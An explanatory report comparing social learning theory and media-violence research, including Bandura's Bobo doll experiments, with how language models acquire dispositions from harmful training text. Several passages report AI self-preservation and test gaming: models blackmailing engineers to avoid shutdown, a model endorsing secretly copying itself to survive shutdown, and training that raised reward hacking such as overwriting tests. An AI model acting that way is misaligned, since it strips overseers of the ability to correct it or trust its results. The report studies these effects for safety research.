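# Social learning theory and media-violence research as analogies for language models trained on harmful text

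## What is being compared, and why does it matter for training data?

Social learning theory is the branch of psychology that studies how people pick up behaviour by watching others. Albert Bandura of Stanford University did the most to develop it. Media-violence research is narrower and examines whether seeing violence on a screen, or reading about it, makes people more aggressive. Psychologists and criminologists have worked on both for decades and still argue about the size of the effects. Developers of large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, face a similar problem because these systems learn from enormous quantities of text, a fair amount of which depicts harm.

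A developer assembling training text can delete a web page that describes a burglary in some detail, keep it unchanged, or rewrite it to keep the information but explain the harm. This rewriting is called recontextualization. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scored web pages for risk from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite those in the lower risk bands. From the worst pages they made dialogues in which an assistant refuses a harmful request. One page in their collection showed a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota, above an empty comment section. In the rewritten version, a child asks about the picture, and a parent explains what a lynching was and why people did it.

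Harmful text is hard to filter out of training data because most pages about harm do not promote it. In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) sorted pages from three large web collections and estimated that 2.1% to 4.1% promoted or taught harm, while 3.4% to 10.6% only discussed it, such as news of a riot or clinical guidance on eating disorders. One of their classifiers caught 61% of the pages that human experts had marked as promoting hate or violence, and 27% of the pages it flagged were false alarms. These figures are rough because the test collection held only 43 pages marked that way. They attribute the errors largely to pages that report a hateful or violent act without endorsing it.

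Which option is best depends on how the page affects its reader. It might teach only facts, such as which locks are weak and what prison sentence a burglar can expect, or it might also instil a disposition to burgle. A disposition here means what a person or a language model tends to do, as distinct from what they know or are able to do. A locksmith and a burglar may know the same things about locks but differ in their dispositions. If text taught only facts, a developer would have to worry about dangerous facts but could leave crime novels alone, whereas if text also shapes dispositions, a novel without a single usable detail could still matter. Rewriting a page is worth the effort only if the new version can pass on the knowledge without the disposition.

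Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, recall that models from across the industry sometimes took plainly harmful actions in fictional test scenarios, such as blackmailing engineers to avoid being shut down. Anthropic, which makes Claude, traced this behaviour to science fiction in the training text, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026). The explanation is plausible, but it is a press account of a developer's diagnosis of its own product, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that varies the text and measures the change in behaviour.

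### Bandura's four processes

Observational learning is learning a behaviour by watching or reading about someone else, without practice or reward. In *Social Learning Theory*, Bandura (1971) argued that this learning happens while the observer is watching, before they have done anything themselves. The standard view before Bandura came from Neal Miller and John Dollard, who argued in 1941 that people learn by imitation only if they perform the copied act and are rewarded for it. Bandura objected that this explains how people come to repeat acts they can already perform, but not how they acquire new ones.

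Psychologists call the person whose behaviour others observe "the model". To avoid confusion, in this report "demonstrator" means that person, whether real or fictional, and "model" always means a language model.

Bandura divided observational learning into four processes: attention, retention, reproduction and motivation. One of his examples, a young child who has learned how to drive by watching, can be extended to illustrate all four. Exposure does not guarantee attention, so a child who spends every journey looking out of the side window learns nothing about driving. A child who does watch must retain the sequence of actions, as images or in words. Bandura pointed out that words can be more efficient, since a route stored as "right, left, right, right, left" is easier to recall accurately than a series of mental pictures. Bandura's child fails at reproduction because she knows the procedure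 but is too short to operate the controls. Some years later she can reach the pedals but lacks the motivation to drive, because she expects trouble if she takes the car or thinks it would be wrong.

Motivation is the process that matters most for depicted harm. "People do not perform everything they learn," Bandura writes in *Social Cognitive Theory of Mass Communication* (2001). He lists three kinds of incentive that decide what they do perform: consequences they experience themselves, consequences they see others experience, and their own approval or disapproval of the act. Psychologists therefore distinguish acquisition (being able to reproduce an observed behaviour) from performance (doing it). In Bandura's 1965 experiment, summarised in UTEP's *Albert Bandura*, children who had watched an adult being punished for aggression copied less of it, but could show just as much once they had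 a reason to.

The distinction between acquisition and performance is similar to, but not quite the same as, the distinction between knowledge and disposition. Performance is what a person does on one occasion, under the incentives present at the time, whereas a disposition is a tendency across many occasions. An experimenter who sees a child hit a doll once has observed performance, and still has to argue that the child has a disposition to act that way.

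The theory also covers learning from text, at least for human readers. Bandura counted verbal description as a form of demonstration, and thought that words gradually take over from physical example as people learn to use language. For example, someone can learn from an instruction manual how to assemble a machine they have never seen anyone assemble.

### How developers build a language model

A language model uses a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, to assign a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word (a token) in a text. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a training program feeds the model text from books, news sites, forums and code, and compares its predictions with what actually comes next. Suppose the text so far is "the burglar broke the", the model gives "window" a probability of 10%, and the next word is "window". The program adjusts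 the parameters slightly so that the model would have given "window" a higher probability. It repeats this across billions of tokens. The procedure rewards only accurate prediction, so it has no separate signal for whether the burglar was right or wrong, although the model does get better at predicting condemnation of him where the surrounding text contains it.

A language model has to learn more than grammar to predict text well. In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. To continue the story plausibly, a model has to represent what each of them wants and knows. Marks et al. call the characters that a model learns to simulate "personas", and the training text contains a huge number of them, including criminals.

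A pretrained model continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers supply dialogues between a user and an assistant and adjust the model's parameters so that the assistant's replies come closer to what they want. Part of this work is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a much smaller set of examples than pretraining uses. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models on about 550 billion tokens of general text and then fine-tuned them on about 4 billion tokens of conversation, a ratio of nearly 140 to 1, before a last round on 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. These were small research models with 6.9 billion parameters, and commercial developers may use different proportions.

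Training changes a model's parameters, while a user's question changes only its context, the text it reads when it answers. Understanding AI's *The many masks LLMs wear* gives an example. A pretrained model asked for the capital of France may carry on with more questions, about Germany, Italy and the UK, since lists of questions are common on the web. If the same question appears in a script with one speaker labelled as the user and the next as the assistant, the model supplies the answer. Its parameters are identical in both cases. The effect of a context ends when the text is gone, but the effect of training stays in the parameters and can show up in any later conversation. An experiment that puts a violent story in the context therefore tests something different from one that trains the model on the same story.

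### When a stated fact becomes a behaviour

In people, knowing about a behaviour seems obviously separate from being inclined to it, but the separation is less reliable in language models. Marks and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which researchers trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they later told the model to respond as Pangolin, it responded in German, although the training had included no demonstrations of anyone doing so. A fact the model had learned about a character shaped its behaviour once it had to play that character, and Marks and colleagues favour the view that an AI assistant is always playing a character.

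Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, tried the same thing with reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task in a way that defeats its purpose, such as tampering with the test that grades one's code. They generated two sets of documents that mentioned the subject about equally often, so a keyword filter could not have distinguished between them. The first set described Claude as never reward hacking, the second described it as prone to reward hacking, and neither contained an example of the behaviour. In their largest model, training on the second set raised the rate of reward hacking from 4.7% to 9.1%, while training on the first lowered it to 3.5%.

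They present this as preliminary work, and they could not explain why one of their models showed no increase at all. The two sets of text were large, at 92 million and 150 million tokens. Realistic post-training substantially weakened the effects and brought the most blatant behaviour, overwriting the tests, back to roughly zero.

Other evidence suggests that what a model has learned affects its behaviour in some situations but not others. *Learning new facts can change LLM behaviour* trained a model to accept that certain AI systems count as moral persons in 2027. In a scenario directly about the welfare of AI systems, the model argued for this view and endorsed secretly copying itself to survive a shutdown. When the conflict between humans and AIs came up less directly, it mostly behaved as it had before.

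Researchers can measure a model's disposition without also measuring its knowledge by spelling out the options in advance. Tice and colleagues, for instance, tell a model that it is designing its own successor and can make the successor loyal to the developers' specification or secretly loyal to the model's own goals. The model can choose without knowing how to do either. They found that text about AI systems in pretraining shifts such choices, and conclude that models learn expectations about behaviour as well as facts. But their documents, like those of Hu and colleagues, were about AI systems, and a model might apply them to the assistant because it is an AI system too. A court report about a human burglar has much less in common with the assistant, and these experiments do not settle whether it has any comparable effect.

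### Reading the numbers

Most of the human evidence is statistical. The correlation coefficient, r, measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 through 0 (no linear relation) to 1. Suppose that 60 of 100 children who watch a lot of violent television get into fights, against 40 of 100 who watch little. Then r is 0.2, and its square, 0.04 or 4%, is the share of the variation in one quantity that goes along with the other. The same data can be described as 4% of the variation, which sounds negligible, or as 20 more children in every hundred getting into fights, which sounds substantial. This is one reason why people can argue for decades over a correlation while agreeing on its value. A correlation also doesn't establish cause, because children who like fighting may prefer violent programmes.

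An odds ratio compares the odds of an outcome in two groups. In the same example, the odds of fighting are 60/40 = 1.5 for the heavy viewers and 40/60 = 0.67 for the light ones, so the odds ratio is 1.5 ÷ 0.67, or about 2.25. The heavy viewers are only one and a half times as likely to fight (60% against 40%), so it would be wrong to read the odds ratio as "more than twice as likely". For rare outcomes, such as suicide or mass murder, the odds ratio is close to the ratio of the percentages.

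A meta-analysis pools many studies into one estimate and gives more weight to the more precise ones. The simplest version weights studies by sample size, so a study of 100 people with r = 0.30 and a study of 300 people with r = 0.10 combine to (100 × 0.30 + 300 × 0.10) ÷ 400 = 0.15. Researchers can only pool the studies they can find, and journals have tended to prefer positive results, which is called publication bias. If ten studies find a correlation of 0.2, ten equally large ones find 0, and only the first ten are published, the published average is 0.2, while the average of all twenty is 0.1.

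Preregistration requires researchers to record their hypothesis, measures and analysis before they see the data, so that they cannot pick whichever result looks best. Someone who tries ten independent measures of aggression, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, has about a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one effect where none exists.

Odds ratios can also be calculated for language models. The rise from 4.7% to 9.1% that Hu and colleagues measured is an odds ratio of about 2. It is not comparable to an odds ratio of 2 among schoolchildren, because the two numbers describe different behaviours and different kinds of exposure.

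### What an analogy can do

Findings about people can suggest what to test in language models. If children copy an aggressor less after seeing him punished, researchers can train two copies of a model on stories that differ only in whether the aggressor is punished at the end, and compare the results. The children's behaviour suggests this experiment but is not evidence about its result.

Maini and colleagues modeled their training data on how adults bring up children, who first meet violence and injustice in supervised settings where someone explains them. In their tests, a model trained only on the safest pages complied with harmful requests more often than one trained on everything, which counts against the simplest lesson one might draw from childhood, to keep harmful material away. Training on rewritten pages worked better. That result shows only that the data helped, since a model might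 benefit from a parent's explanation of a lynching for reasons unrelated to why a child would.

There is some reason to expect findings about humans to carry over to language models, because the models learned from text written by people and largely about them. Marks and colleagues think it sensible to reason about the assistant as a character with goals and values, but warn that it may be a mistake to attribute these to the underlying model. Anthropic's summary of the same work, *Persona selection model*, notes that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and raises the possibility that longer and more intensive post-training will make AI systems less like the personas they learned from text. A human finding that accurately predicted an earlier model's behaviour might then be a poor guide to a later model's, so each new generation needs to be tested separately.

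## Do people learn aggression they do not copy?

Bandura's claim that people learn acts they never perform rests mainly on a few experiments with children at Stanford University's nursery school in the early 1960s. The children watched an adult attack a Bobo doll, an inflatable clown that rocks back upright when someone hits it. Researchers then measured how much of the attack the children copied.

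### Live adults, films and a cartoon cat

In *Transmission of Aggression Through Imitation of Aggressive Models*, Bandura, Ross and Ross (1961) tested 36 boys and 36 girls with an average age of four years and four months. A third of the children watched an aggressive adult, a third watched a quiet one, and a third saw neither. To account for existing differences in aggression, the researchers grouped the children into trios with similar aggression ratings and randomly assigned one child from each trio to each condition.

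The experimenter sat each child at a table to make potato prints while the adult played in the opposite corner. The quiet adult put together a construction toy and ignored the Bobo doll. The aggressive adult did the same for about a minute, then attacked the doll. This adult sat on it and punched its nose, hit its head with a mallet, threw it in the air and kicked it around the room, shouting "Pow" and "Sock him in the nose". Bandura and colleagues chose these acts because children seldom do them unprompted. Most children will punch a Bobo doll without any example, so punching alone would have been weak evidence of imitation.

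After ten minutes the experimenter took each child to a room of attractive toys, waited until the child was absorbed in them, and then said she was saving them for other children. The researchers thought watching aggression might reduce a child's own urge to be aggressive, so they wanted every child at least mildly provoked before the test. The results therefore describe how children behave after being frustrated.

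The test lasted 20 minutes, in a room with a smaller Bobo doll, a mallet, dart guns, crayons, a tea set and farm animals. Observers behind a one-way mirror scored the child's behaviour every five seconds. Twenty-two of the 24 children who had watched the aggressive adult performed the novel acts. About 70% of the other 48 scored zero for imitation. Roughly a third of the children who had seen the attack also repeated the adult's harmless remarks, such as "He sure is a tough fella", and no other child did.

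Ordinary forms of aggression changed less. Watching the attack made no reliable difference to how often children punched the doll or played with the guns. Children who watched it hit other objects with the mallet more often than children who had seen no demonstrator (20.0 times on average against 13.3), but the difference was not statistically significant. Watching the quiet adult also had an effect, mostly on girls. Girls who had done so used the mallet aggressively 0.5 times on average, against 13.1 for girls who had seen no demonstrator.

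Bandura and colleagues acknowledged that an adult who hits a doll unchallenged may simply signal to a child that hitting is allowed. Permission could explain why a frustrated child becomes more aggressive, but not why the child sits on the doll and punches it in the nose, so the novelty of these acts is especially important to the argument.

Boys copied more of the physical aggression than girls did, but not more of the verbal aggression, and the male demonstrator seemed to have more influence than the female one. Some children had views about who should be fighting. One said, "That's not the way for a lady to behave," and a girl called the man "a good fighter like Daddy". But the study used only one adult of each sex, so the researchers could not tell whether the children were responding to the demonstrator's sex or to something else about these two people.

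In 1963 the same three researchers published a larger version with 96 children, which compared adults attacking a doll in person, the same adults doing so on film, and a film of someone dressed as a cartoon cat. Average total aggression scores were 83 after the live attack, 92 after the film of the adults and 99 after the cartoon, compared with 54 for children who saw no attack. On this measure, film was no weaker than a live demonstration. The children copied the cat's particular acts less closely, so they learned less from the cartoon about how to attack a doll, but they were at least as willing to be aggressive after watching it.

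### An aggressor who wins

These demonstrators experienced no consequences. In a separate study from 1963, Bandura and the two Rosses showed children a five-minute television programme in which one man, Rocky, attacks another, Johnny, over his toys. In one version, Rocky wins and enjoys the spoils. In another, he behaves the same way but receives a severe beating. One control group saw vigorous but harmless play, and a second saw no programme. The study included 80 children, half of them girls, and the raters did not know what each child had seen.

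Children who saw Rocky win copied him more than children who saw him beaten. Many children, particularly girls, copied very little in any condition, so the researchers used statistical tests that compare ranks instead of averages.

When the experimenter interviewed the children afterwards, those who had seen Rocky win called him mean and bossy. Many still said they would rather be him than the other character, explaining that he had got the toys. Their disapproval was presumably sincere, but it did not stop them from copying him. An observer can learn from a story both that an act is wrong and that it works, so a child's opinion of Rocky is a poor guide to what the child will do next.

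Children in the experiment who saw Rocky beaten might have copied him less because they remembered less of what he did, or because they remembered it and held back. Counting imitations in a playroom cannot show which explanation is right, and the researchers recommended further work to distinguish learning from performance.

### Punishment and the offer of juice

In a study published in 1965, Bandura showed 66 children, half boys and half girls, a film of a man attacking a Bobo doll in several unusual ways and saying a different unusual phrase with each. Every child saw the same attack, followed by one of three endings. In the first, another adult praises the man as a champion and gives him sweets and drinks. In the second, another adult calls him a bully and spanks him with a rolled-up magazine. In the third, the film stops after the attack.

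Each child then went into a room with a Bobo doll and other toys. The experimenter gave no instructions at this stage, according to a caption from the textbook publisher Macmillan. Children who had seen the man punished copied fewer of his acts than those who had seen him rewarded or had seen no consequences, and these last two groups differed little. Boys copied more than girls did.

Then the experimenter came back with fruit juice and stickers, and offered the child some for each of the man's acts the child could reproduce. The difference between the three groups disappeared. According to Macmillan's account, virtually all the children reproduced acts from the film, whichever ending they had watched. The gap between boys and girls also shrank considerably. Much of that gap had come from what the children were willing to show, so the free-play test alone would have exaggerated the difference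 in how much aggression boys and girls had learned.

Bandura concluded that seeing the man punished had discouraged the children from performing his acts but had not prevented them from learning them. If they had not learned the acts, they could not have reproduced them when offered juice. Overall, the children also imitated more when offered juice than they had in free play, so free play understated what they had learned even when nobody in the film was punished.

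The comparison is convincing partly because the punishment comes after the attack. All three groups have watched the same attack in full by the time the second adult arrives with the magazine, so the punishment could hardly reduce their attention to it. The experiment therefore shows only that punishment at the end leaves learning largely intact. A film that showed the man being hit after every blow might give a different result, because a child who is frightened or looks away may miss what comes next.

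The order of the two tests also favours Bandura's interpretation. Children who saw the man rewarded had already practised more of his acts in free play before anyone offered them juice, which should have given them an advantage in the second test. The children who saw him punished did just as well without that extra practice.

With only 22 children for each ending, Bandura's experiment could have missed a modest difference in what they had learned, so the lack of a significant difference does not show that the groups learned equally. The experiment also does not show whether the children needed a reward or whether permission would have been enough, because an adult who offers juice to see the attack also makes it clear that the child will not get into trouble.

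Macmillan compares Bandura's explanation to Edward Tolman's account of latent learning. Tolman let rats wander through a maze for days without food at the end, and they showed little sign of having learned the route. Once he put food there, they soon ran the maze about as well as rats he had rewarded from the start. Unlike the rats, Bandura's children had not practised the acts, only watched them. In both cases the reward revealed learning that had taken place without it. Miller and Dollard's reward-based theory of imitation could not explain such learning.

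### Was it only a game with a doll?

A Bobo doll is made to be hit, and critics have argued that children who hit one are playing. Bandura's team had partly anticipated this objection by scoring ordinary punches separately from the novel acts. The narrator of Macmillan's *Bandura's Bobo Doll*, a short film with footage of the children, answers that instructors test bombardiers on simulated targets, not on San Francisco. This reply works well for what the children had learned but much less well for whether they would hurt anyone, since a trainee who hits a practice target has shown skill, not an inclination to bomb cities. In a 1969 experiment by Hanratty and colleagues, some young boys who had watched a film of an attack on a human clown went on to hit a clown in person, so the copying is not confined to inflatable dolls. A playroom is still very different from a school or a street, and EBSCO's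 reference article on the Bobo doll describes generalisation to other life situations as a question researchers are still studying.

The novelty of the toy probably inflated Bandura's results. Brian Kniveton and Geoffrey Stephenson reported in 1970 that children who had already played with the toys copied a filmed aggressor less than children who had not. A child who has never seen a Bobo doll has few ideas about what to do with it besides what the adult did. But the toys were equally new to all of Bandura's groups, so novelty alone cannot explain why only the children who had seen the attack reproduced it. Kniveton and Stephenson's finding does suggest that the same children would copy less at home with their own things than they did in a strange room.

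Children may also have guessed what the adults wanted. Grant Noble, a British psychologist, described a child who arrived at a laboratory and told her mother that there was the doll they had to hit. The 1961 procedure made such guesses easy, because an adult demonstrated an attack and another then put the child in a room with the same kind of doll and a mallet. In the 1965 study, the children who saw the man spanked may have concluded that hitting the doll was against the rules there, and those who saw him praised may have concluded that it was welcome. They would still have needed to remember the attack to reproduce it for juice, so the study would remain evidence that they had learned it. It would be weaker evidence of a lasting inhibition, because a child who is only following the supposed rules of one room may behave differently in the next.

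All of these tests took place soon after the demonstration. ShortCutsTV's *Bandura, Ross & Ross (1961) then and now* (2017), a teaching handout, contrasts them with a 2009 study by Bartlett and colleagues, who measured aggressive thoughts, feelings, heart rate, and how much hot sauce participants would give to someone who disliked spicy food. They found that violent material affected these measures only briefly. But someone can calm down within minutes and still remember how to do what they saw. David Hicks tested this kind of memory in 1965 by bringing children back six months after a single film, and found that they could still reproduce some of the aggressive acts.

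The samples were small and came from a single university's nursery school. The 1961 study had only six children in each combination of the child's sex, the demonstrator's sex and the demonstrator's behaviour. Bandura and colleagues warned that comparing subgroups in this way tends to pick up chance differences, and a few of the differences they called significant had p-values of 0.06 or 0.07, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The man who acted as the male demonstrator also scored all 72 sessions, including those of children who had watched him. A second observer independently scored half of the sessions and agreed closely, but both could usually recognise a child who had seen the attack as soon as that child reached for the mallet. These problems do not seriously undermine the finding that 22 of 24 children performed the novel acts, but the conclusions about boys, girls and male demonstrators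 are much less secure.

The 1965 difference between what children had learned and what they did unprompted is the finding that has held up best. Anyone studying a learner therefore has to ask both what it has learned and under what conditions it will use it. An observer who watched only the free play would have wrongly concluded that the children who saw the aggression punished had learned less, because that difference disappeared when the children were offered juice to reproduce what they had seen. What a child reproduces for juice also does not predict how that child will treat a brother a week later with no adult in the room. Similarly, a language model trained on stories in which every villain is caught may behave well afterwards and still have learned the villains' methods, and a single kind of test cannot rule that out.

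## Which ways of showing violence make copying more likely?

Children in Bandura's 1965 experiment copied an aggressor less when the film ended with his punishment, although the attack itself was the same. Researchers at four American universities looked for such differences across American television in the National Television Violence Study, which ran from 1994 to 1997. They listed contextual features, which are aspects of how a programme depicts a violent act, such as who commits it, why, and what follows, and counted how often each appeared.

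### Sampling and coding

Barbara Wilson, a senior researcher on the National Television Violence Study, describes its methods in an encyclopedia article of the same name. The cable industry's trade association paid $3.3 million for the study after Senator Paul Simon and other politicians called on the entertainment industry to examine how it depicted violence. Each year the researchers recorded about 2,700 hours from 23 channels. They picked programmes at random over nine months until they had a full week for each channel, so that a war or a school shooting in any one week could not distort the sample. They left out news and sport.

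The researchers defined violence as using physical force to harm a living being, credibly threatening to do so, or the visible results of violence that happened off screen. More than 50 students a year, each with about 60 hours of training, coded the programmes. They coded each violent interaction for the attacker, the motive and the victim's pain; each scene for reward, punishment, humour and blood; and each whole programme for realism and lasting harm.

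*Violence on American Television* (Hwang, 2001), a thesis based on the third year's data, describes how coders recorded both the injury a programme showed and the injury the same act would cause a real person. A cartoon character who is hit by a falling anvil but unhurt would score "none" for the injury shown and "extreme" for the real injury. Coders agreed more closely on whether an act was justified (a median of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement) than on how much pain the victim showed (0.70).

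These counts describe programmes and don't measure how viewers react to them. The researchers therefore used earlier experiments to predict whether each contextual feature raises or lowers the risk that viewers learn aggression. They found 80 that had varied some contextual feature, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *A Review of Research on the Impact of Violence in Entertainment Media* (2000).

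### Violence that seems deserved

The American psychologist Leonard Berkowitz and his colleague Edna Rawlings predicted that justified violence makes viewers more aggressive and unjustified violence makes them less so. The main evidence comes from Berkowitz's experiments, which began as a reply to a 1961 result from Seymour Feshbach. Feshbach had reported that angry people were less hostile after a violent film, as if watching had released their anger. Berkowitz and Rawlings suspected that the violence had looked undeserved, and that guilt or sympathy had held the viewers back.

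*Media violence and subsequent behavior* (Mueller, 1976) describes a 1963 experiment that tested whether viewers become more hostile when film violence is presented as deserved. An experimenter insulted some participants and treated the others neutrally. Half of the participants were then told that a man in a film deserved the beating he takes, and half that he did not. After watching the film, they all filled in a questionnaire about the experimenter. Among the insulted participants, those told the beating was deserved gave more hostile answers. Among the others, what they were told made no difference.

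A critical answer on a questionnaire is a weak form of aggression, so in 1964 Berkowitz let participants give electric shocks to an accomplice who had provoked them. Again, justified violence increased aggression only in people who had a reason to be angry. In 1967 he and Russell Geen also varied the accomplice's name. Insulted participants were most aggressive when they thought the beating was deserved and the accomplice had the same name as the victim.

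One version of the experiment, co-authored by Corwin and Heironimus, included a neutral film. Insulted participants were most aggressive after the justified beating, less so after the unjustified one, and least aggressive after the neutral film. This complicates the prediction that unjustified violence lowers the risk, because it did so only compared with justified violence, not compared with no violence.

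The effect also appeared among young offenders, not only university students. In *Reactions of Juvenile Delinquents to “Justified” and “Less Justified” Movie Violence* (1974), young offenders who had been insulted read that a boxer in a film was either a callous exploiter or a more sympathetic man, then watched him lose a fight. Those told he was an exploiter gave stronger shocks than a group who saw no film, but only "somewhat" stronger shocks than those told he was more sympathetic.

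Mueller also describes a competing explanation from Percy Tannenbaum and Dolf Zillmann, in which a violent film excites people and someone who has just been insulted mistakes the leftover excitement for anger. That would explain why the effect usually disappears when participants are treated neutrally. It doesn't easily explain why the introduction matters when the film is the same, unless viewers find a deserved beating more exciting. The psychologist Jonathan Freedman also raises the objection that participants do what they think the researcher wants, which is harder to rule out here. Participants could reasonably take it as approval when a researcher tells them a man deserved his beating and then gives them a chance to shock someone who was rude to them.

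Participants in Berkowitz's experiments watched a beating and then pressed a button, so they weren't copying what they saw. The experiments are evidence that a justification makes people more willing to hurt someone, which is an effect on performance. They don't show that viewers learn more from justified violence. The television researchers grouped both effects under "learning aggression".

Revilla, Dávila and Fernández-Villanueva (2021) argue instead that rewarded illegitimate violence is much more worrying than legitimate violence with good results, which may even be a positive example. Their study counts what television shows, so it cannot settle which kind should cause more concern. Berkowitz measured retaliation by people with a grievance, so his results provide little evidence about whether viewers without one learn from a successful thief that crime is rewarded.

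### Reward, punishment and pain

The prediction that reward encourages copying and punishment discourages it is based largely on Bandura's experiments with children. In his 1965 experiment, praising the attacker did little to increase imitation, so a scene may encourage copying without any reward, as long as nobody objects to the violence.

In 71% of violent scenes on American television, nobody showed remorse, criticised the violence or penalised it at the time. This count leaves out later punishment, so a murder scene counts as unpunished even if police arrest the murderer in the last five minutes. In a little more than a third of violent programmes, villains went unpunished throughout the plot. Wilson considers the count by scene especially relevant to children under seven, who pay attention mostly to what happens straight away and may not connect a late arrest with an earlier crime.

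Visible pain and harm should make copying less likely, but there is much less evidence for this. *The Influence of Media Violence on Youth* (Anderson et al., 2003), a review of the field, cites two unpublished experiments in which angry participants watched a boxing match. Those who then heard that the loser had died were less aggressive towards the person who had angered them. In a 1985 study by Malamuth and Check, people listened to an account of a rape. Those who heard that the victim suffered were afterwards less likely to accept common myths about rape than those who heard that she became aroused. This was a change in belief, and people don't always act on their beliefs.

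Repeated exposure to suffering might have the opposite effect, because viewers can get used to it. Anderson and colleagues note that people who react less strongly to violent scenes tend to be more aggressive, but they conclude that the few available studies do not allow a firm answer. Wilson reports that victims appeared unhurt in about half of violent incidents on television, and that only 15% of violent programmes showed any lasting effect on the victim's family, friends or community.

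### Likeable heroes, realism, gore, guns and jokes

Viewers should be more likely to copy an attractive aggressor. Hwang cites a 1983 experiment by Liss and colleagues in which children behaved more aggressively after a cartoon with violent superheroes than after violent cartoons without them. The cartoons also differed in other ways, so the superheroes may not explain the result. Anderson and colleagues suggest that an actor's power and charisma can matter more than similarity to the viewer, because African American children in a study from the early 1970s imitated white male actors more than African American ones. Wilson reports that "good" characters started nearly 40% of violent incidents. Hwang gives 28% for the third year, and adds that "good" included characters who were partly bad.

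Realistic violence also tends to have a larger effect than fantasy violence, except on young children. In Bandura's research, nursery-school children were about as aggressive after watching a cartoon cat as after watching a filmed adult, and children under seven often cannot tell fantasy from reality on a screen.

The researchers expected graphic violence to increase aggression and visible pain to reduce it, although a bleeding victim is usually in visible pain too. Coders separated the two by counting blood and dismemberment as graphic detail, and screams or a hand clutching a wound as pain. Part of the case against gore is that it makes viewers less sensitive, but Anderson and colleagues say researchers have yet to establish whether this leads to violent behaviour. According to Education Week's *Study Finds Violence Is Prevalent in Children's TV Shows* (1998), only 5% to 6% of violent scenes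 on television were explicit or graphic, while a quarter of violent depictions showed a gun.

Guns and knives are on the list because seeing a weapon can prompt violent thoughts. Experiments support this, but a weapon can have that effect without appearing in a story. Humour is on the list because it may make violence seem rewarding or trivial. About 40% of violent scenes had a humorous context. Hwang cites two experiments in support of the prediction, from 1970 and 1978, which is little evidence for such a common feature.

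### One robbery, written twice

Suppose Sam, a popular young man, walks into a shop, threatens the owner with a pistol, knocks him down and takes the cash. In the grievance version, the owner had cheated Sam's mother out of her savings. The owner falls out of view without a sound, Sam escapes, and his mother thanks him. In the gambling version, Sam wants money for a bet. The owner groans and holds his ribs, police arrest Sam at the door, and months later the owner still cannot lift a box.

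| Feature | Grievance version | Gambling version | Predicted effect of the change | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perpetrator | Likeable | Likeable | None | Experiments, some comparing different cartoons |
| Motive | Justified | Unjustified | Less aggression | Several experiments, with an effect mainly in angry viewers |
| Reward or punishment | Thanks, no arrest | Immediate arrest | Less copying | Experiments with children |
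| Pain and harm | None visible | Pain and lasting injury | Less aggression | Few experiments, two of them unpublished |
| Realism | Realistic | Realistic | None | Experiments, with young children an exception |
| Weapon | Pistol | Pistol | None | Experiments on the sight of weapons |
| Graphic detail | No blood | No blood | None | Partly inferred from desensitisation |
| Humour | None | None | None | Few experiments |

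The researchers labeled scenes "high-risk" if they combined an attractive perpetrator, justified violence, no punishment, little harm to the victim and a realistic setting. The grievance version has all five features. Wilson and her colleagues estimated that an American preschooler who watched mostly cartoons would see more than 500 high-risk scenes a year.

If police arrested Sam a week later, coders would record the robbery scene as unpunished and count the arrest only when judging the whole programme. A writer who added a pool of blood to make the harm clearer would also be adding something the researchers expected to increase aggression. Their list can't be used to weigh these two effects against each other, because they predicted only whether each feature would increase or reduce aggression, not by how much.

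Even if viewers of the gambling version were less aggressive, we couldn't tell whether the motive, the arrest or the injury was responsible. Separating three features that each have two settings takes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions of the story, and separating all eight features takes 256. The 80 experiments average only ten per feature, and not all of them changed one thing at a time. Berkowitz's experiments, which varied the introduction, and Bandura's, which varied the ending, came close to doing so because everything else on the screen stayed the same. The "high-risk" label goes beyond what such experiments show, because it relies on effects found separately adding up when the features appear together.

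Ordinary television is unlikely to supply the missing evidence, because the features tend to occur together. In Hwang's data, 64% of the violence by good characters was justified, compared with 5% of the violence by bad ones. Researchers surveying viewers would therefore have trouble separating the effect of liking a character from the effect of thinking his violence was justified.

The effect also depends on the viewer's age. A 1994 review of 217 studies found the largest effects in children under five, but the effect did not shrink steadily with age. In experiments, college students showed effects at least as large as those in children aged 6 to 11. Anderson and colleagues warn that the comparison is unreliable, because researchers often measured behaviour in children and aggressive thoughts in students.

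Researchers can vary how much viewers identify with an aggressor without changing the film. In a 1973 experiment by Leyens and Picus, a violent film had a stronger effect on people who had been asked to imagine themselves as its protagonist. Children may identify most easily with characters their own age, and *Engaging in violence on American television* (Wilson, Colvin and Smith, 2002) found that child aggressors were more often attractive than adult ones, less likely to be punished, and did less visible harm to their victims. Huesmann and colleagues followed children for 15 years and found that those who had both watched violence and identified with violent characters were the most likely to be aggressive as adults, though this is only a correlation. A viewer who sides with the robber in a scene may react quite differently from one who sides with the shopkeeper, and coding the script cannot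 capture that difference.

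## How much does violent media raise aggression?

Psychologists on both sides of this dispute find that people who consume more violent media are, on average, slightly more aggressive. They disagree about whether the media cause the difference and whether it is big enough to matter. Since 1994 the main pooled estimates of the correlation have fallen from 0.31 to about 0.06. Over the same period most research moved from television to video games, in which players commit violence as well as watch it, so the two figures don't measure quite the same thing.

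### From 0.31 to 0.06

The 0.31 comes from Haejung Paik and George Comstock's 1994 review, which pooled 217 experiments and surveys on film and television. The experiments typically tested people soon after a short clip, and they found effects about twice as large as the surveys of ordinary viewing did.

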